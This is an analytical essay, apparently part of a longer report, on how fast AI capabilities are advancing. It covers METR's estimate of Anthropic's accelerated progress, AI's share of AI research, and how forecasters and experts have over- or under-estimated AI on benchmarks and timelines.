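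Outsiders could not easily have seen this, because part of the gain is in models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, which would make 1.4 the better estimate, or that other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

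Epoch's public index may now show the same change. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would be about 167 in November 2026, but Globaia's chart of Epoch's data shows 174. One score is weak evidence of a new trend.

### What the old cues imply

The dam changed how high the river rose after a given amount of rain. In AI, the size of the pretraining run, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, used to be a useful cue because larger runs gave better systems. Developers have since put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, into letting models reason longer in use, and into agents that work on a task for hours with software tools.

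Epoch's estimates show how much weaker the cue has become. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about a fifth as much computing power to train as GPT-4 and scored 13.5 points higher. Grok 4, from the company xAI, took perhaps seven or eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. The estimates are rough, and R1 came almost two years after GPT-4, so ordinary improvements in method explain part of its advantage. Such improvements had been weakening the link between size and ability for years, so the change is probably more gradual than the closing of a dam.

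Most people have never known the size of a training run and judge AI progress by the answers they get in a chat window. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reported OpenAI's finding that improvements to its models hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered most questions well enough. That year, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, which mostly benefited programmers who use agents.

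This kind of change is easy to miss, because a conscientious person might put the same ten questions to every new system and find each time that little has changed. The questions were a good test when systems often got them wrong, but once they become easy, they keep confirming an old opinion about AI, much as some companies in the share-price experiment kept confirming the old formula.

### New cases and new demands

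The forecaster who had learned on storms of up to 100 mm had no experience of 150 mm. Someone who learned about AI by asking it questions and giving it short programming jobs likewise has no experience of it on tasks that take a person two working days. Even METR has few such tasks, so nobody has much experience of how often, or in what ways, systems fail on them. Other cases are new in kind. Globaia reports, from Anthropic's own data, that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Someone who has used one system in one window has learned little about errors that agents might pass to one another.

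What people need from a system has changed too. A user can often judge the answer to a question at a glance, but a manager who hands over a ten-hour task needs to know whether the result is right without redoing the work. Suppose the system succeeds half the time. If checking takes one hour, the manager saves 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 hours per task on average. If checking takes six hours, he loses an hour. Finding quick ways to check the system's work is now more valuable to him than his old skill of knowing which questions it gets wrong.

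Safety evaluators used to ask mainly whether a system could do something dangerous, and now they also ask how much it speeds up the building of its successors. Anthropic has set a threshold that should give early warning of such acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

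### Whether AI research speeds itself up

If AI systems do a growing part of the research that improves AI systems, each advance could speed up the next. The rate of progress would then keep changing, and even the colleague who remembers the doubling time would fall behind.

Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude, its AI system, rate each month how much of each task it did. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it takes a general request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Though Claude was rating its own work, its ratings matched the staff's exactly 59% of the time, more often than two members of staff matched each other (35%).

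How much AI speeds up research is hard to measure. A METR experiment with programmers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats this as close to a lower bound because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a few months later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model.

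According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the staff's own figures very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Counting code avoids self-reports, but the amount of code may grow faster than productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers must be more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. Work other than coding limits the gain. If writing code takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, she can get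 at most twice as much done, unless AI also helps with the other half.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. It saw no clear bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

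An assessment by an outside body with this much access is better evidence than a company's own claims, and METR took no payment. But Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material on most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

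Even if METR's estimate is right, a doubling of speed is not yet proof of a loop. It could have come from a single improvement, after which progress continues at the new pace. Suppose that the index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30. In a loop, the speed might double again with every 30 points gained:

speed = 30 × 2^(points gained ÷ 30) points a year

The table compares the three possibilities.

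| Months from now | Points gained at the old pace | Points gained after a single jump | Points gained in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 51 |

After three months the jump and the loop differ by less than a point, which is smaller than the uncertainty in any one system's score. After a year they are easy to tell apart. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite speed after about 17 months, which is impossible, so bottlenecks must slow any real loop at some point. Globaia reports that AI Futures Project's own model gives four to five years' worth of progress in 2027 if there is a loop, and two years' worth if there was only a jump.

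### The case for continuity

The strongest argument that the regime has not changed is that the trends have been smooth. The time horizon grew from seconds to hours over six years while developers changed their methods several times. The index kept to a nearly straight line for two years after reasoning models arrived, even as developers introduced agents and used much more reinforcement learning. If each new method only keeps an old trend going, someone who trusted the trend and ignored the methods would have predicted progress well.

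The apparent speed-ups also have more ordinary explanations. METR acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the recent doubling is a return to normal. The forum post *General capability* argues that the spacing of the index, like that of IQ, depends on modelling assumptions, so equal gains in points need not be equal gains in ability. It adds that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models.

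The growth of a total can accelerate even when the growth of each part does not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it increased.

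An older dispute supports continuity too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were missing in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time almost never succeeds. At 80% it succeeds in 11% of cases, at 90% in 35% and at 99% in 90%. Steady improvement on each symbol therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

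This argument helps a user much less than it helps someone who can measure the underlying ability, because a user often needs all ten symbols to be correct. A smooth trend in ability can therefore be a sudden change for the user, and a system that failed at a job on every attempt last year may have been close to succeeding.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest case against a change of regime in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. Methods, useful products and their adoption each advance at their own speed, and adoption depends on how quickly people, firms and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them. On this view, a better benchmark score is an early step in a long process, and experienced people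 in a field may judge the pace of change there better than those who watch AI closely.

This view can hold even if METR is right about Anthropic, because the two concern different outcomes. A hospital manager's belief about what an AI system can do may be a year out of date while her sense of how long hospitals take to adopt new technology is still accurate. Revenue that grows several-fold a year is some evidence that adoption is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but companies can spend heavily on a tool before they reorganise their work around it.

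### Evidence that would tell the views apart

The first test is how fast the index rises over the coming year. If it returns to the pace Epoch measured for 2024–2026, the high score of November 2026 was an outlier. If it rises steadily at about twice that pace, a second structural break has occurred, and people can learn the new rate. Only a rate that keeps increasing would support the loop, and on the figures above that should take six months to a year to show.

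Similar measurements at other companies would settle which reading of METR's figure of 1.4 is right. If OpenAI and Google had also sped up inside their laboratories, catching up could not explain Anthropic's gain. Such a study would need the same access to unreleased models. A less redacted report would let outsiders test the estimate that 80% of the gain comes from AI.

The kind of task matters as much as the company. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks with easily checked results, and METR warns that such tasks may overstate the improvement. If systems improve just as quickly on messy work with no clear measure of success, much of the case for continuity weakens. If they improve more slowly on that work, the index will keep rising while experienced people correctly find that their jobs have changed less than the scores suggest.

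If AI systems were improving themselves without help, some of Anthropic's 378 kinds of research work should move from being led by Claude to being fully automated, including the choice of what to study. According to Globaia, Epoch separately rated such work in June 2026 and judged that AI led the writing and reviewing of code, while people still decided what to work on and how to divide the computing power. As long as people make those choices, their speed limits how fast AI can improve itself.

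## How judgements formed on earlier AI systems have fared

If AI systems improve as fast as the trends suggest, a judgement formed on last year's system should already be out of date. Researchers and forecasters have written enough predictions since about 2020 to check this. Most of the recorded errors are underestimates of progress, but some predictions put advances too early, and it is not clear that long experience of AI caused either kind of error.

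### How one failure becomes a belief about every system

Someone gives an AI system a job, it fails, and they conclude that AI can't do that job. The failure involved one system and one set of instructions, but the conclusion covers every later system too. The chess specialists who rejected a sound plan overgeneralised in a similar way.

The belief that AI can't do a task lasts because it stops people from trying again. Suppose that a system's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the length of the task. A system with a one-hour horizon then has 1 to 4 odds on a four-hour task, or a 20% chance of success. Three attempts will all fail about half the time, and a person who sees three failures may sensibly give up. A later system with a 16-hour horizon has 4 to 1 odds on the same task and less than a 1% chance of failing three times in a row, but the person who gave up never tries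 it. Unlike the river forecaster, who gets a new reading with every storm, this person gets no new evidence.

People who use the newest systems every day notice the steps that go wrong and hardly notice the ones that work, so the remaining flaws can take up more of their attention even as the system improves. This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal.

### Old results cited against newer models

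Researchers also generalise from one system to all systems in published work. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman gave the name underclaiming to statements that imply the best AI systems are much less capable than they are. One of his examples starts with a good experiment from 2017, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang used a simple program to add text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The additions fooled many of the best systems but not people. The table gives scores out of 100 on the original test and on two altered versions.

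| System | Year | Original test | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The systems tested in 2017 all predated modern pretraining. Within two years of that test, error on the altered versions had roughly halved, from 61 to 31 points on one and from 50 to 23 on the other. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

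XLNet still lost 12 to 20 points when the text changed, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Bowman had no results on these passages for the best systems of 2021. He claimed only that nobody could assume those systems failed as the 2017 systems had.

Careful research can mislead in the same way because it takes time. Bowman randomly picked ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, so a reader of this literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have studied with the same tools, scored 96%.

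Researchers build some tests by asking people to write questions that a particular system gets wrong, and discarding any it answers correctly. That system scores zero by construction, and similar systems will do badly too, so a low score is weak evidence of what any of them can do.

Bowman considered hype a serious problem but thought that many researchers were overcorrecting for it. Some simply needed a failure to cite because their papers proposed a remedy. He asked researchers who describe a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes. Developers try to reproduce successes and remove failures in the next generation of models, so an old success is better evidence about a new system than an old failure is.

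### The 2022 tournament

Bowman's examples show individual researchers making this mistake but not how common it is. The Forecasting Research Institute collected more systematic evidence in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts across many subjects, and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease.

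*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rewards encouraged both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

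By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of these questions were about AI. Three were about AI performance on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

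| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question would.

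### Whether base rates were to blame

The generalists may have done worse because they relied too heavily on base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and superforecasters usually start from one and move away only for a good reason. This works well for wars and elections, but a person who thinks that test scores normally rise by a few points a year will greatly underestimate a rise of forty. The experts' knowledge of AI may have kept them from making this mistake.

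The rest of the tournament does not fit this reading well. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which a base rate is hard to beat.

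On the climate questions, the experts' optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with 0.32 million for the superforecasters, and the true figure was about 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. If specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, they would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen without any special insight into either.

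Part of the gap on AI may also come from some forecasters having heard the latest news sooner. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, compared the groups in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). In July 2022, close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts, a system called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In that round superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better just because they heard about Minerva soon enough.

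The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round but stayed below the experts. The true scores for 2024 were not yet known when Steinhardt wrote, so he used the 2023 forecasts of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as a stand-in. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated group's 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Metaculus forecasts gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%, so both groups were overconfident, the superforecasters more so.

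Metaculus forecasts and Steinhardt's own tied for first in his ranking, ahead of those of the tournament's AI experts. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so a lack of specialist training does not by itself explain the superforecasters' errors. Forecasters on a third platform, Hypermind, did worst. They had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for mid-2022, when the true figure was 50.3%, and a year later they were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt was grading his own work on only two questions, but he had published his reasoning in advance and could check it. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

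*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from Steinhardt's results that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters had not, but his own account supports a weaker conclusion. The experts he remembered as too cautious in 2022 had told him their opinions in hallway conversations, while those who did well had chosen to take part and had written down numbers, with a small reward for accuracy. Asking people for a number may improve their judgement even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

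The base-rate reading is right in one limited respect. For AI in 2022, the choice of base rate mattered more than the decision to use one. After Minerva, the usual yearly change in the best score was a poor guide, and it was better to look at how often forecasts had been too low. One participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress.

### Forecasts for 2025

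Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year in a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media. Epoch AI scored the forecasts. Nearly three-quarters of respondents claimed professional or academic experience of AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

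| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
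| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2022, though some respondents had the advantage of knowing that the year would start from a higher level. OpenAI announced its o3 model at about this time, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many respondents reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

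The largest forecasting error was in revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI remarks that the respondents probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, and they still guessed about half the true figure.

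Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. They did not expect AI to give useful help to people without expertise.

People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate in their predictions for the next year as people who expected them later. A forecaster's general outlook on AI was therefore a poor guide to their short-term accuracy.

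### A rule of thumb that was too slow

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has forecast AI progress for years, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were roughly 15 and 40 hours, and the longest time horizon at that point was about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The new estimate was still below her median, but with ten months left she no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

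She traced the error to a rule she had picked up, that the horizon doubles twice a year. The table shows what different doubling times imply if the horizon is five hours at the start of the year.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| about 7 months | 2019–2025 | 16 hours |
| 6 months (her rule of thumb) | none exactly | 20 hours |
| about 4 months | since 2024 | 43 hours |
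| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours |

Cotra had raised her figure from 20 hours to 24 because she suspected that the pace had increased, and she now thinks that the previous year alone would have been a better guide than the previous seven years. She knew the newer estimates, but the old figure came to mind first and she adjusted it too little, much as the participants in the urn experiments moved too little from their last answer.

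Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. METR's tasks are probably too short to test that guess. The 12-hour estimate already had a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and four of them every time.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that dismissing every human researcher and engineer would slow progress by only 25%. Other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, but in February she again thought it about right. If it does not happen, that will be little evidence against her forecast, because events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

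### Karpathy and the coding agents

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and led it at Tesla, changed his mind about AI agents faster than most. In October 2025 he said that "they just don't work" and expected them to need a decade of work. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, and that agents wrote about 80% of it in December. In a February 2026 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

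By that account, his October verdict was right about the systems he had, but he overestimated how long it would stay right. The same mistake would have mattered little a year earlier, but by late 2025 such a judgement could be out of date within two months.

There is some doubt about the date, however. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In the same post, which *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* reproduces, he suspected that he could be ten times as powerful if he properly combined tools that had become available over the previous year or so. If he was right, part of the ability already existed when he dismissed it, and his skill at using it was part of what changed in December. A better model and more practice would both have raised the share of code he handed over, and his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

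Karpathy kept many of his criticisms when he changed his mind about whether the systems were worth using. He still finds that the models make wrong assumptions and build on them, fail to ask when something is unclear, and write a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He advises people to watch them closely on any code that matters.

### The expert panel

One person's reversal may be unusual, so it helps to question a large group regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts mostly agreed in the first three rounds, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists did not differ systematically from economists or policy specialists.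 The median expert expected faster progress than the public did, and much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

The institute first presented one of the panel's results as if experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match, and a panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose it while thinking the scenario itself much less or much more likely.

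The fourth round covered AI research and development. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Another question was when AI would beat superforecasters' 2024 accuracy on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in the fifth round expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The superforecasters had been the most cautious group on MATH and MMLU, but they expected the fastest progress in forecasting, their own specialty.

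Even they may have been too slow. In the summer of 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The panel's question required more than parity, and the claim is disputed. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that AI models had not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though the sample was small. It added that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the models by a large margin in every quarterly contest. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since the institute runs the benchmark and Good Judgment sells superforecasting.

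The panel's longest forecasts cannot be scored for decades. In the eighth round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined demandingly as a system better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Panellists also answered a question repeated from the first round, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking the same people the same questions again would eventually show who revises their forecasts and how quickly.

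### Forecasts that came too early

Other confident predictions overestimated AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, whose account of intuition as recognition underlies much of the research on expertise, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train them. Both men were leading experts in AI, and both used progress on part of a job to predict when machines could do all of it.

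Some recent forecasts also predicted change too soon. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the true share. Some expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and fear of AI would attract wide attention. They had forecast test scores well but assumed the public would react to them. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, partly because respondents expected scores to climb steeply towards the top of the scale.

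Several people known for expecting very fast progress also lengthened their timelines in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said late that year that events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and moved his own estimate to around 2030. His co-author Eli Lifland had a median of about 2031, according to Epoch AI. Within months, Cotra was shortening her timelines. Revisions of this size are small compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, and a forecaster who changed course every quarter would be making the same mistake as participants in the noisy urn experiments who reacted to each ball.

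### What the sceptics claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that machines need to learn a model of how the world behaves, mainly by observing it, and use it to predict and plan. He thinks systems that learn mostly from text lack such a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are unreliable on cases that differ from their training data, and that making them larger would not fix this. He wants to combine them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Both men still hold their main positions.

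Jeremy Howard, who helped develop methods that language models use, reports something similar from his own research. A system can be very clever on one step and miss the most basic premises on the next, and he takes this as a sign that he has left the range of its training data.

These arguments contain two kinds of claim. A list of things that current systems get wrong goes out of date quickly, as Bowman's examples did. Fast progress on benchmarks does not refute a claim that a method cannot lead to human-level intelligence, because that claim is not a prediction about next year's test scores. Bowman found researchers confusing the two. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepted this under their definition, but other researchers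 cited it as if it showed that language models do badly on tasks, which it does not.

Claims about the limits of a method are also hard to test, because developers now combine training on text with images, reinforcement learning and software tools. If such a system does something a sceptic thought impossible, the sceptic can reply that it is no longer a pure language model. That may be true, and Marcus could even count it as confirmation, since much of the software these systems use follows explicit rules. But a forecaster needs to know in advance which results would count against the claim. Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about human-level intelligence, their claims could be a poor guide to which jobs a company can hand over to AI next year.

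### What carried over

Some of what people learned from earlier systems still holds, and the most useful lessons are regularities in how systems improve. Researchers found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as they add computing power and data. Bowman thought these scaling laws could be used to forecast future models, though he noted that the successes so far mostly concerned this prediction error and not abilities that users would recognise. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index are later attempts to find regularities in the abilities themselves. Cotra mistakenly used an old slope for one of them.

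Steinhardt had argued that new abilities can appear in larger models without warning, so current trends are an unreliable guide. In 2022 he added that empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far, even across such changes. His best case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a neural network fail. Researchers discovered these in 2013, and as far as he knew they had affected every neural network since, through several changes of method. He also cited the finding that more pretraining lets a model learn a new task from fewer examples. He was less certain of a third finding, that networks behave fairly sensibly in unfamiliar situations if their training data were varied and they had already become very accurate.

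He supported this with an example from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, some researchers chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, and other biologists doubted that anything so simple could reveal much about larger organisms. Yet the virus research, and later work on bacteria, led to discoveries that hold for people too. One reader objected that the researchers already knew a great deal about the larger organisms they hoped to explain, whereas an alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two. The objection is strong for AI, because nobody has yet seen the systems to which today's findings are supposed to apply.

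Steinhardt's and Bowman's examples are more compatible than they first seem. Jia and Liang had created adversarial examples for reading tests. The size of the failure they measured was out of date within two years, but people who looked for misleading inputs could still find them. The difference may be how hard developers had already tried to remove the fault. Bowman discounts old failures because developers work to fix them, so a failure that has survived nearly ten years of such work deserves much more weight than one reported last month. Karpathy's remaining complaints about coding agents are too recent to have been tested in this way.

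### Whether experience of AI is a liability

The records compare experts with generalists and with the public, but none compares AI experts by when they entered the field. The 2025 survey comes closest because it collected respondents' years of experience in AI. Based on the published percentages, about 245 had up to five years of experience and about 60 had more. Epoch AI did not report whether the two groups differed in accuracy. The tournament's published scores and Steinhardt's comparison both group people by type of expertise.

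Without a comparison between people who entered AI at different times, it remains unproven that experience is a liability in the field. The two financial studies that made this kind of comparison grouped managers by age or starting year, and found that newcomers bought more of the assets that later collapsed. An equivalent study in AI would put the same short-term questions to people who started before pretraining, in the BERT years and after ChatGPT, and score their answers. It would have to allow for the possibility that people who stayed in the field for fifteen years are unusually committed or optimistic. Any difference between the groups would also need to appear on questions where the systems the older researchers started with are a poor guide, and disappear on questions where those systems are a good guide. Otherwise, the cause might only be that people in senior jobs spend less time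 using the newest models.
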